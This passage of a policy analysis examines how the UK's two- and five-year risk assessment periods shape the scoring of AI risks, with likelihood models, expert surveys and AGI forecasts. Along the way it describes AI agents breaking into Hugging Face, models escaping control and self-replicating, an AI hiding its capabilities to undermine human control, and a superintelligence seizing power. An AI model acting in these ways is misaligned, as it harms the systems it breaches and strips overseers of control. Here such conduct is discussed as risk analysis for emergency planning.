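Over two years, the chemical leak is nearly three times as likely as the AI catastrophe. The two are equally likely over a little more than six years, and over 25 years the AI catastrophe is more than twice as likely as the leak. Two officials who agree on every rate in the example could therefore rank the risks in opposite orders if one assessed them over two years and the other over ten.

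On today's scale, the illustrative AI risk would score 1 over the one-year period that officials used for accidents in the 2020 register, and 4 over the 20-year period of the first NSRA.

Under the UK government's older NSRA guidance, officials were to set aside a scenario if its chance was below 1 in 100,000 "over the next one to two years". The AI risk in the example would score low but would not be left out, because its likelihood is about 0.1% even over one year, nearly a hundred times the threshold. The guidance did not specify whether to use one year or two. Using two doubles the likelihood of a chemical leak but nearly quadruples that of a two-stage risk.

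### Attack or accident?

The UK register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so an AI scenario's likelihood depends partly on whether officials classify it as malicious. In the example, the same rates give 0.4% for an attack and 2.1% for an accident, which is more than five times as high.

Each column of the likelihood scale covers a fivefold range, so a likelihood that falls by more than a factor of five always drops at least one column, unless it was already in the lowest. When the assessment period shortens from five years to two, the likelihood of a constant risk falls by only a factor of about two and a half, so its score might not change. For example, an event with a 20% chance over five years has about a 9% chance over two, and both figures score 4.

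The 2026 register shows how close the two categories can be. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that it added scenarios for cyber attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The UK government's guide also lists accidental damage to the water supply and non-malicious disruption to data infrastructure.

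Many AI scenarios don't fit either category well. A criminal who uses a model to break into a water company clearly intends harm, but it is much less clear who, if anyone, intended harm when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An official could reasonably call that a cyber attack, because of what happened to the victim, or an accident, because no person wanted it to happen. The choice would change the likelihood score even if everyone agreed on how dangerous the scenario was.

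The published method doesn't correct for the difference between the two assessment periods. In the *Risk assessment methodology*, the Cabinet Office describes the percentage for attacks as comparable with the percentage for accidents and hazards, and says a common scale allows "like-for-like comparison between risks". In its 2026 guide, the government similarly tells businesses that the consistent approach lets them compare threats accurately. Both documents state the two periods, but neither explains how to adjust for the difference. The classified NSRA may contain an adjustment that the government hasn't published.

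The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the Academy's review of the NSRA, advises organisations to clearly define the uncertainty on each axis of a risk matrix, because the matrix will not be meaningful otherwise. This is difficult when the likelihood axis covers two years for some entries and five for others.

For constant risks, the adjustment is easy. If P₂ is the likelihood over two years, the likelihood over five is:

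P₅ = 1 − (1 − P₂)^2.5

A cyber attack that scores 4 has a 5–25% chance over two years, equivalent to about 12–51% over five. If officials used the five-year scale, any such attack with a two-year likelihood above about 11% would move to the top column.

The same adjustment would understate the two-stage AI risk. It would turn 0.4% into 0.9%, less than half the correct figure of 2.1%, because it does not account for the extra time in which the capability could arrive. Officials who wanted a five-year figure would have to assess years three to five separately.

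The effect of a one-column difference depends on how officials use the matrix. The older guidance let them divide it into red, amber, yellow and green areas. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while planners could cover lower-rated risks through general preparations for their common consequences. A scenario near the edge of the red area could therefore lose its own plan because officials had classified it as an attack.

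Officials' judgements may not follow the arithmetic. They rate attacks from intent, capability and vulnerability, which are not yearly rates, so an official who combines them into a single percentage might well give the same answer for the next two years as for the next five. Using different periods for attacks and accidents would then distort the scores less than the example suggests, but the attack percentages wouldn't really be two-year likelihoods.

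### When the rates are not constant

The two-stage model assumes that the dangerous capability does not yet exist. Once it arrives, only the second stage remains, and the risk stays constant at the rate h. In the example, the two-year likelihood would rise more than tenfold, from 0.4% to 3.9%, while the five-year likelihood would rise less than fivefold, from 2.1% to 9.5%.

When a capability arrives, a two-year rating becomes more inaccurate than a five-year one. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, there is about a 14% chance that the capability arrives in the 18 months between two UK registers. The published figure could then be ten times too low for much of that time, even if officials had judged every rate correctly. This is another reason to combine a short assessment period with frequent revisions.

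For cyber attacks, part of the first stage may already be over, because the models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range can do something, at least in tests, that their predecessors couldn't at the start of 2026. A constant or rising rate probably describes AI-assisted hacking better than the two-stage model. The two-stage model is a better fit for a loss of control through self-replication, if one believes that current models can't yet self-replicate reliably outside a test.

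Slow adoption adds a third stage to some harms, such as an AI-driven failure of the payments system, which can happen only after banks have adopted the AI. With three stages, the likelihood of the harm over a short period grows with the cube of the period's length.

The yearly rate of harm may also rise gradually as models improve, rather than jump when a capability arrives. The table compares the five-year and two-year likelihoods under different assumptions, using approximations that hold for small probabilities.

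| Assumption | Likelihood over 5 years divided by likelihood over 2 years |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, or capability already present | 2.5 |
| Rate that doubles every two years | 4.7 |
| Two stages | 6.3 |
| Rate that doubles every year | 10 |
| Three stages | 16 |

A fast rise in capability doesn't imply an equally fast rise in danger, so the task horizon's doubling time of four months can't simply be applied to the rate of harm. A rate that started at 0.01% a year and doubled every four months would pass 100% a year in less than four and a half years. The rate could even fall after a capability arrives, if defenders learn to deal with it. Most of the danger would then come in the first year or two, and the likelihood would level off over longer assessment periods.

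The long-period figures are also the least reliable. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the capability is impossible, and that otherwise it arrives at a rate of 20% a year. The average rate is still 10%, and the two-year likelihood is still roughly 0.4%. But the 25-year likelihood falls from 26% to 16%, because there is a 50% chance that the capability never arrives. A longer period captures more of the risk, but the resulting likelihood depends heavily on whether the technology will work at all, which officials know very little about.

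### Do experts' answers depend on the period?

In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, over 1,300 experts rated global risks for the current year, the period to 2028 and the period to 2036. They ranked adverse outcomes of AI technologies 30th over two years and 5th over ten. A reader who saw only the two-year list would have little reason to prepare for AI, but would treat it as one of the world's main problems if they saw only the ten-year list.

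We would expect this pattern if the experts thought the most harmful capabilities were still to come. But the survey supports the model only loosely. Respondents ranked risks by severity and did not estimate probabilities. They probably took likelihood into account too, because the length of the period should have made little difference if they had considered only how bad each outcome would be, but nobody can tell how much weight they gave it. Ranks are also relative, so AI could have moved up partly because other risks moved down, such as geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals), which came first both for 2026 and over two years.

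The category is also much broader than catastrophe. The World Economic Forum's chapter on the long-term risks of AI covers jobs, society and military uses. A gradual loss of jobs would rank higher over ten years than over two even if AI gained no new capabilities, because the damage accumulates.

Two other groups of experts have given percentages, both for five-year periods. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI and its risks. The researchers, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, each member sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

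Each expert rated only the AI risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

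With no new precautions, the average likelihood of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks at 21.0%. With precautions, both fell to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. If officials accepted these figures, all 24 would score at least 4 on the UK scale over five years, the score given to a pandemic.

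There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and note that such people may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research showing that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The figures for different risks can't be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

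The financial threshold is also fairly easy to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year. If losses accumulate over the period, a longer period raises the likelihood in a way that neither a constant rate nor a two-stage model captures. A type of AI fraud that cost $25 billion every year would total $50 billion over two years and $125 billion over five. With a $100 billion threshold, extending the period from two years to five would raise its likelihood of being a catastrophe from 0% to 100%.

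Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise, short enough for experts to rely on trends they could already see and long enough to include sudden jumps in AI's capability or use. Since they asked about only one period, their results can't show how much the experts' answers would have differed for a two-year or ten-year period.

The definition of the harm and the choice of experts may matter more than the length of the period. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments have produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own highest estimate is about 60 times the top of that range. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, and part probably comes from who took part. By comparison, lengthening the period from two years to five multiplies the likelihood by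 2.5 to 10 in most of the cases above.

The other estimate comes from Australia and uses the UK's method. In August 2025 a campaign published the AI Legislation Stress Test, which drew on 64 experts in AI and public policy, according to the Australians for AI Safety press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The organisers wanted to show the Australian government which AI risks its existing regulators could not handle. They summarised the results in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, which an Australian security think tank publishes.

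The experts judged how likely each of five AI threats was to cause at least moderate harm within five years, and how bad the harm would be. They gave a 10–20% chance to one threat, a developer losing control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment. The organisers concluded that, on the UK's scale, this threat was comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences.

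The comparison of likelihoods is weak because the Australian and British figures cover different levels of harm. In the Australian estimate, "moderate" harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost. The UK's 5–25% for a pandemic is the likelihood of the reasonable worst-case scenario, in which up to half the population has symptoms. The Australian percentage therefore includes events far less severe than the one the British percentage describes. For a proper comparison, the experts would have had to estimate the likelihood of one particular, severe loss of control.

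The Delphi figures raise a similar problem. The panel gave about a 17% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, if nobody took new precautions. This is close to the Australian figure for loss of control, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was about 100,000 times higher. The Delphi panel was considering the whole world and the categories do not match exactly, but these differences are unlikely to offset the higher threshold so closely. The percentages are probably better evidence of how worried the experts were than of how often such events would happen.

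The Australian study's estimates can still illustrate the effect of the UK's two assessment periods. Its organisers used five years for every threat. The experts' top priority was AI that gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyber attacks. They put its likelihood at 40–50% over five years, which scores 5. Harm of this kind would come from attackers, and the UK would assess attacks over two years. At a constant rate, the likelihood over that period would be about 18–24%, which scores 4.

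Loss of control would also score 4 if officials treated it as an accident and kept the five-year period. The two threats would then share a column, even though the experts considered one two to five times as likely as the other. If officials instead treated the AI system as an attacker, the period would be two years, and the chance of a loss of control would be about 4–9%, assuming a constant rate. In a two-stage model where the capability has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance would be about 2–5%, and the score would fall to 3.

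## Do short assessment periods exclude transformative AI by construction?

In the examples so far, a shorter assessment period lowered an AI risk's score but did not remove it from the register. A stronger complaint is that short periods keep transformative AI out altogether, whatever anyone learns about it.

A rule excludes something by construction if no evidence about that thing could get it included. A register of floods excludes earthquakes by construction, because even proof that a large earthquake was due next month would not qualify it for the register. A register of floods with at least a 1% chance of happening also leaves out some floods, but not by construction, because new rainfall data could raise their estimated probability above 1%.

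An assessment period of two or five years might exclude transformative AI by itself, or only in combination with other rules, such as the one that sends slow-building challenges to the CRA. If the period is enough by itself, no reform can work without lengthening it, but if the exclusion also depends on other rules, a government could lengthen the period and change nothing.

In one sense the strict claim is trivially true, because any assessment that ends in July 2031 leaves out whatever happens in August 2031. This matters little for floods, because flood risk changes slowly, but it may matter more for AI. However, nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the period alone can exclude it only if officials can be sure it will arrive after the period ends.

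### The case for exclusion

On 1 October 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the register focuses on discrete events that require an emergency response and are "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Jarvis, 2025, *Climate Change*).

Jarvis was answering a question about climate tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly and may not change back. Like transformative AI, tipping points have uncertain timing and could have enormous effects. Jarvis replied that the government recognises climate change as a driver of chronic risk and encourages policy makers to consider how it might interact with acute risks. He did not say whether the register included any tipping points.

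Someone who expects transformative AI in about ten years could conclude that it does not belong in the register. It would arrive after a five-year assessment period had ended, and its effects on jobs and institutions would build up slowly, so they would count as chronic. Officials could then leave out the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, because a reasonable worst-case scenario does not include highly unlikely variations.

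The think tank CLTR comes close to making this argument, but it did not blame the assessment period for AI's absence from the acute risks in the 2023 register. Its response to the register complained about that absence and asked the government to assess chronic and extreme risks over 15 to 25 years. These points were the first and last items on a list of ten. Its examples of acute AI harms were worse accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation, all of which could happen within two years.

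Jarvis's word "likely" also makes the rule sound stricter than it is. Under the older guidance, a risk could qualify with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes a national power outage as a "low likelihood but catastrophic level risk" and counts it among the most significant risks in the register. A pandemic has one of the higher likelihood scores, yet its chance of occurring within five years is at most one in four. The strict claim would be true only if the chance of an AI emergency were below the entry threshold and stayed there whatever new evidence appeared.

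### What forecasters expect by 2028 and 2031

A two-year assessment period counted from the latest register's publication in July 2026 ends in July 2028, and a five-year period ends in July 2031. Forecasters disagree about how much AI will change by those dates, partly because they are forecasting different things.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Clark can see unpublished work that outside forecasters cannot, but his company benefits when people believe its technology will soon be very powerful.

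Some others in the industry expect a similar milestone soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, four months before the two-year period ends, though this is a target rather than a forecast. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, reads their letter as a claim that the companies are close to fully automating that research.

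Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, hosts questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. As of 26 July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028. That question requires one system that can pass for human in a text conversation, do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The median forecast for the harder question, on the "first general AI system", was October 2032. That system must also pass a tougher conversation test and assemble a complicated model car.

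The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

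| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Chance by July 2028 | Chance by July 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor unaided | about 60% by end of 2028 | 30% to 60% | about 60% or more |
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes several tests | August 2028 | just under 50% | over 50% |
| Metaculus, harder question | Tougher tests, plus robotics | October 2032 | under 50% | under 50% |
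| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 | 0.03% to 4.5% (calculated below) | 0.5% to 11% (calculated below) |

None of these milestones is the same as AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A company could automate its AI research without much immediate effect on the rest of the economy, but AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could probably transform the economy.

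There are also good reasons not to rely on any single date. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a forum on AGI for about 80 people at the US Capitol. Some participants warned that past forecasts had been unreliable, and several noted that experts' forecast dates had repeatedly moved closer as AI improved, according to the group's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

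### What a median of 2050 implies for the next five years

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are the most favourable to the strict claim, because their median of 2050 is about 19 years after the five-year period ends. But a median is only the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A healthy 40-year-old will probably live past 80, yet many people of that age buy life insurance because the chance of dying sooner is small but important.

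How much of the probability falls in the next few years depends on the forecaster's view of the years before 2050. A simple formula can represent several views:

P = 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−(t/24)^s))

Here t is the number of years after July 2026, and 24 is the number of years from then to mid-2050. The 0.8 is the panel's 80%, treated for simplicity as the chance that AGI ever arrives. The value of s sets how much of the probability comes late. If s is 1, the chance is the same every year until AGI arrives. If s is 2 or 3, it starts low and rises, as it would if researchers still had to make several breakthroughs in turn. These values of s are illustrative and do not come from the panel.

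| How the yearly chance changes | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (s = 1) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 11% |
| Rises steadily (s = 2) | 0.10% | 0.38% | 2.4% |
| Rises faster and faster (s = 3) | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Even the smallest figure, 0.004%, is four times the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%). However, the threshold applied to harmful scenarios, and the arrival of AGI is not in itself an emergency. For an AGI scenario to qualify, the chance that AGI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a national emergency within the same year, would have to reach 0.001%. The chance of an emergency would have to be at least 1 in 100 if the yearly chance of AGI rises steadily, or about 1 in 4 if it rises faster and faster.

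An official could therefore accept the slowest forecast here, assign most of its probability to later years, and justifiably leave AGI out of the register. But that decision would rest on a judgement about the evidence, which the official could revise after a surprising advance. The strict claim is false because a period that lets new evidence change the outcome does not exclude AGI by construction.

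The calculation also assumes that nothing serious can happen before AGI arrives. Participants in the forum at the US Capitol expected important capabilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal, and several warned that even partial advances could have outsized consequences. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they could not outperform professionals in every occupation.

A Canadian government workshop considered transformative AI within a five-year period. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held the workshop on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030. These ranged from AI stalling at roughly its current level to one or more superintelligent systems (far more capable than people) escaping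 human control.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop, recommends that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and says the time left could be as short as one to two years. It explains that the organisers deliberately included scenarios that may seem unlikely, to reveal neglected risks. The UK also uses a five-year period for accidents but asks officials to discount the unlikely extremes. The workshop shows that officials can discuss transformative AI within a five-year period if they choose scenarios differently. It lasted only one day and its findings were preliminary, so it does not prove that superintelligence belongs in a national register.

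### Where the UK puts loss of control

The UK government explains where it assesses AI by pointing to how it classifies the risk. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the CRA covered it, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) included loss-of-control scenarios in its AI risk register. He did not mention the two- or five-year period.

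The next register came out less than five months later. The UK government's guide describes several new entries, including a digital resilience failure, interference in democracy and disruption to the criminal justice system, but none for loss of control. The government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the published register, so a loss-of-control scenario could be in the classified NSRA.

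Loss of control could be a chronic or an acute risk, depending on how it happens. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguished two possibilities. People might gradually stop supervising AI properly, because its decisions were too fast or complex to check or because competitors were automating too. Or an AI system might actively undermine human control, for example by hiding what it can do. The gradual version is clearly chronic, but the active version could be sudden, which would make it acute.

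DSIT's AI risk register might fill this gap, but little about it is public. Feryal Clark, then a minister, told Parliament that the department set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to maintain the register, which covers risks to national security, the economy and society (Clark, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The team assesses and monitors the risks and identifies which part of government is responsible for each, according to an answer from the previous government (Bhatti, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

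That government had committed to publishing the register. When asked how many risks it contained, the department gave no number but wrote that publication would begin in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). In December 2024, after a change of government, Vallance (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

The register's assessment period and revision interval do not appear to be public. Vallance told Parliament in February 2025 that the Central AI Risk Function "actively maintained" it, which suggests that the team does not wait for occasional editions to update it, but the published part of his answer on its upkeep gave no timetable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials rate the risk of loss of control over two years or twenty, or compare their rating with the likelihood of a pandemic.

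The AI risk register has probably also moved out of DSIT. On 22 July 2026, the UK Government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. Responsibility for AI went to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and to the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. If the register went with it, the Cabinet Office may now help run it as well as coordinate the NSRA, which would make it easier to move a scenario from one to the other.

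On 5 March 2026, Narayan, then a DSIT minister, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including possible "very rapid progress with transformative impacts" (Narayan 2026). But in response to another question about how the department defined loss of control, Narayan gave no definition. Asked whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute without naming a method or an assessment period.

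### Is it right to leave transformative AI out?

Some people would defend the omission on the grounds that the register is for emergency planners, which is why the Cabinet Office (2023) limited it to discrete events. A county's emergency planners can arrange shelters for a flood, but they could do little about superintelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some people go further and argue that AGI is too incoherent a concept, or too distant, to deserve sustained attention from policymakers now.

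The complaint about the concept of AGI is fair. Speakers at the forum defined it in several ways. One described it as general mental labour that could expand as long as there were enough computers, and another as a system that could "automate the process of automation". Systems fitting these definitions would lead to different emergencies. The UK's method needs a specific scenario, and officials could not write one for "AGI" in general.

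The objection is less convincing for loss of control. The UK government commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study how to prepare for and respond to loss-of-control incidents. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND's July 2025 report recommended an agreed definition, criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for escalating a warning and measures for rapid containment. These are ordinary parts of an emergency plan. The government evidently thought loss of control was specific enough to plan for, even though it classes AI as a chronic risk.

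Those who consider AGI too distant also have to answer the argument that uncertainty about its arrival is a reason to start preparing early. Many participants at the US Capitol favoured "no-regrets" preparations, which would be useful whenever AGI arrived. Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, made a similar point in October 2025 when he said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. He was explaining why security agencies should think about autonomous AI and did not call for adding it to the register.

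Jarvis could reply that the government is already doing this work elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer for measures that only central government and AI companies can take, such as shutting down a model or isolating a data centre. It is less helpful to a hospital or telephone company that might have to cope with the consequences, because the register exists partly to inform such organisations and they cannot read a department's unpublished assessment.

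The case for leaving superintelligence out of national risk registers is fairly strong, since nobody can yet describe its consequences in enough detail for emergency planners. There is less reason to leave out a sudden loss of control, because an entry could describe a model that copies itself to thousands of computers and disrupts telecommunications for a week. That scenario is no more speculative in form than a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen.

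### Which rule does the excluding?

The table shows the effect of changing each rule separately in three scenarios. In the first, a model suddenly escapes control and disrupts telecommunications. In the second, companies and government departments gradually hand decisions over to AI until people cannot take those decisions back. In the third, a superintelligent system permanently takes power from humanity.

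| Rule changed, with the others left alone | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control | Superintelligence takes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess all risks over 20 years | Higher likelihood, but it could already qualify | Still chronic, so still out | Less likely to count as a remote extreme |
| Assess acute and chronic risks together | Officials could no longer set it aside as part of a chronic topic | Could qualify | Little change |
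| Keep highly unlikely variations | More severe scenario | Little change | Could qualify |
| Accept risks without a precedent | Easier to assess | Easier to assess | Easier to assess, but still hard |

Only the acute/chronic sorting excludes one of these scenarios by construction. Even if officials became certain that people will gradually lose control of AI by 2030, they could not put that in the register, because it is not a discrete event. They would have to put it in the CRA, or find a sudden emergency that it might cause and put that in the register instead. They already have to look for such links whenever they update the NSRA.

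The register's history supports this conclusion. The 2020 edition included antimicrobial resistance despite its two-year assessment period. The 2023 edition used a longer period for accidents and natural hazards but left out chronic risks. If the short period had been excluding slow-building risks, the longer one should have led to more of them being included. This evidence is not conclusive, because the government changed the assessment period and the treatment of chronic risks at the same time.

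The first NSRA, in 2010, looked 20 years ahead, yet AI was not among the 15 risks in its tiers. A long assessment period was therefore not enough by itself for AI to be included. This is an imperfect test, because far fewer people were worried about AI then, and its absence probably had more to do with what officials knew than with any rule.

Discounting unlikely variations keeps a risk in the register but limits how bad its scenario can be, and officials may set that limit too close to past experience. CLTR points out that in the 2017 register, officials expected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza. COVID-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. CLTR also objected that the pandemic scenario in the 2023 register still used a 2.5% fatality rate from a 2011 influenza strategy. The government's modelling group had written in November 2018 that it could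 not rule out a higher rate.

The assessment period has most of its effect through the discounting rule, because whether a scenario is highly unlikely depends on how far ahead officials look. In the earlier example, where the chance of AGI rises steadily, AGI has a 0.38% chance of arriving within two years and about a 31% chance within 20. An official might dismiss a scenario that depended on AGI as a remote extreme over two years but not over 20. The weaker claim is therefore correct for the most extreme scenarios, because a short period makes them look improbable and the discounting rule then removes them.

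A strict requirement for precedent would also exclude transformative AI by construction, since nothing has a precedent the first time it happens. The older guidance did not require it. The UK government listed historical precedent as one kind of background information for a scenario, alongside intelligence reports and accurate datasets. Departments could also propose a new risk based on new research or a change in an attacker's capability. However, officials could set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it, and past events are often the easiest evidence to use.

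Several changes in the 2026 register followed real incidents. The UK government says in its guide that it added the digital resilience failure after the global IT outage of July 2024, and added the cyber attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on that sector. It also drew on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for its power outage scenario. But the register also includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, even though no nuclear war has ever started by mistake. Officials can evidently assess an unprecedented event when they are willing to rely on analysis.

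Even if the government relaxed all these rules, officials could leave out a sudden loss of control because its consequences were too similar to another entry's. If a runaway model shut down telecommunications, officials might decide that an existing cyber attack scenario already represented the damage. To justify a separate entry, a department would have to show that the consequences were different. It could argue, for example, that a model still copying itself would keep interfering with repairs, and that there might be nobody to negotiate with or arrest.

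Officials who prefer to work from past events now have a small one to study: the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in the month the 2026 register came out. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it on 4 September 2026 (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government thought the incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework and whether the requirements for reporting such incidents were adequate.

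## Would looking further ahead solve the problem?

If a short assessment period makes some AI risks look too unlikely to matter, a longer one seems the obvious remedy. Critics of the UK's method were calling for a longer period, mostly because of COVID-19, well before AI became a common reason to want one. Since then the government has lengthened the period for some risks and published the CRA, a separate document about the long term.

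### What the critics asked for

The most detailed proposal is in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee that wrote it heard 85 witnesses between November 2020 and June 2021, when the NSRA looked two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the NSRA, defended the short period, saying that officials could describe a risk with more nuance over a short time and were less sure how it would develop over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

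The committee recommended a five-year period for the whole NSRA, with officials reassessing every risk annually and fast-changing risks more often. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, the most significant risks and "chronologically unpredictable" ones. A sudden loss of control of an AI system would belong in the last group, so officials would have had to assess it over 15 years even if they did not class it as chronic.

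Neither request was unprecedented, since the public register had covered five years until 2020 and the first NSRA had looked 20 years ahead.

Resilience First (2021), a group that promotes resilience among businesses, had a similar complaint about the 2020 register, which scored likelihood over a single year. The group said that an emerging risk unlikely to occur within that year might not get the attention it deserved, and considered this a lesson of COVID-19.

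The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that short assessment periods can discourage long-term measures and miss emerging risks, but it did not recommend a specific length. Its recommendations mostly concerned other parts of the method. Besides the flexible timetable described earlier, it wanted a separate but linked process for chronic risks.

In 2023, CLTR welcomed the five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, but it wanted chronic and extreme risks assessed over 15 to 25 years.

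Hall (2025), a co-founder of Resilience First, argued for looking about ten years ahead, however imperfectly, because hospitals and flood defences take so long to plan and build.

Lead times are a stronger argument for looking further ahead when the danger has yet to arise. In the earlier two-stage example, an AI catastrophe becomes possible only after a new capability arrives. Its likelihood is about 20% over 20 years, but only about 4 percentage points of that fall in the first seven years. A safeguard that takes seven years to build would prevent nothing within a five-year assessment period and would look like a waste of money. Over 20 years, it would be ready in time for about four-fifths of the risk. For a chemical leak with a constant yearly chance, a safeguard with the same lead time would be ready for just under two-thirds of the risk.

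The argument applies to only some preparations for AI. A hospital trust might need most of a decade to replace its old computer systems, but it needs only a few months to write and rehearse a plan for working without them.

### What the government changed

In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed to assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate". They made an exception for attacks because they thought the uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". They also agreed to update the NSRA continuously and to assess chronic risks by a different method. Ministers accepted many of the committee's proposed changes to the NSRA, but their response did not mention the 15-year assessment.

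Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, raised the omission in January 2023 and asked what assurance the government could give that it would look beyond five years. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, agreed that the main focus was on the next five years and offered to discuss it with him later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). In the same speech she named AI as a chronic risk, so ministers had decided to classify it that way two and a half years before they published the CRA.

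| Who asked | What they wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords committee | 5 years for the whole NSRA, plus a 15-year assessment of some risks | 5 years for accidents and hazards, still 2 for attacks; no 15-year likelihood ratings |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | A timetable that suits each risk; a linked process for chronic risks | More frequent updates to the NSRA; the CRA |
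| CLTR | 15 to 25 years for chronic and extreme risks | The CRA, with no stated assessment period |
| Hall | About 10 years | The same 5- and 2-year periods in the 2026 register |

The critics therefore got most of what they asked for on accidents and natural hazards. Whether they did for AI depends largely on how well the CRA substitutes for the 15-year assessment.

### The CRA as a long-range assessment

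The UK government's July 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis covers 26 chronic risks, including "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote it together, judged that probabilities work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. Instead, they gathered evidence, used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine possible futures, and then mapped how the risks could make each other worse.

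The AI entry is four pages long, and half a page of it is predictions. It lists two "short-term trajectories": AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, and easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers. It also lists two "longer-term uncertainties": how many jobs AI will destroy or create, and whether countries will start an AI arms race.

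None of the four has a date or a probability. Readers cannot tell whether "short-term" means one year or five, or whether officials consider an arms race likely. They also cannot compare AI with a pandemic, for which the register gives a likelihood.

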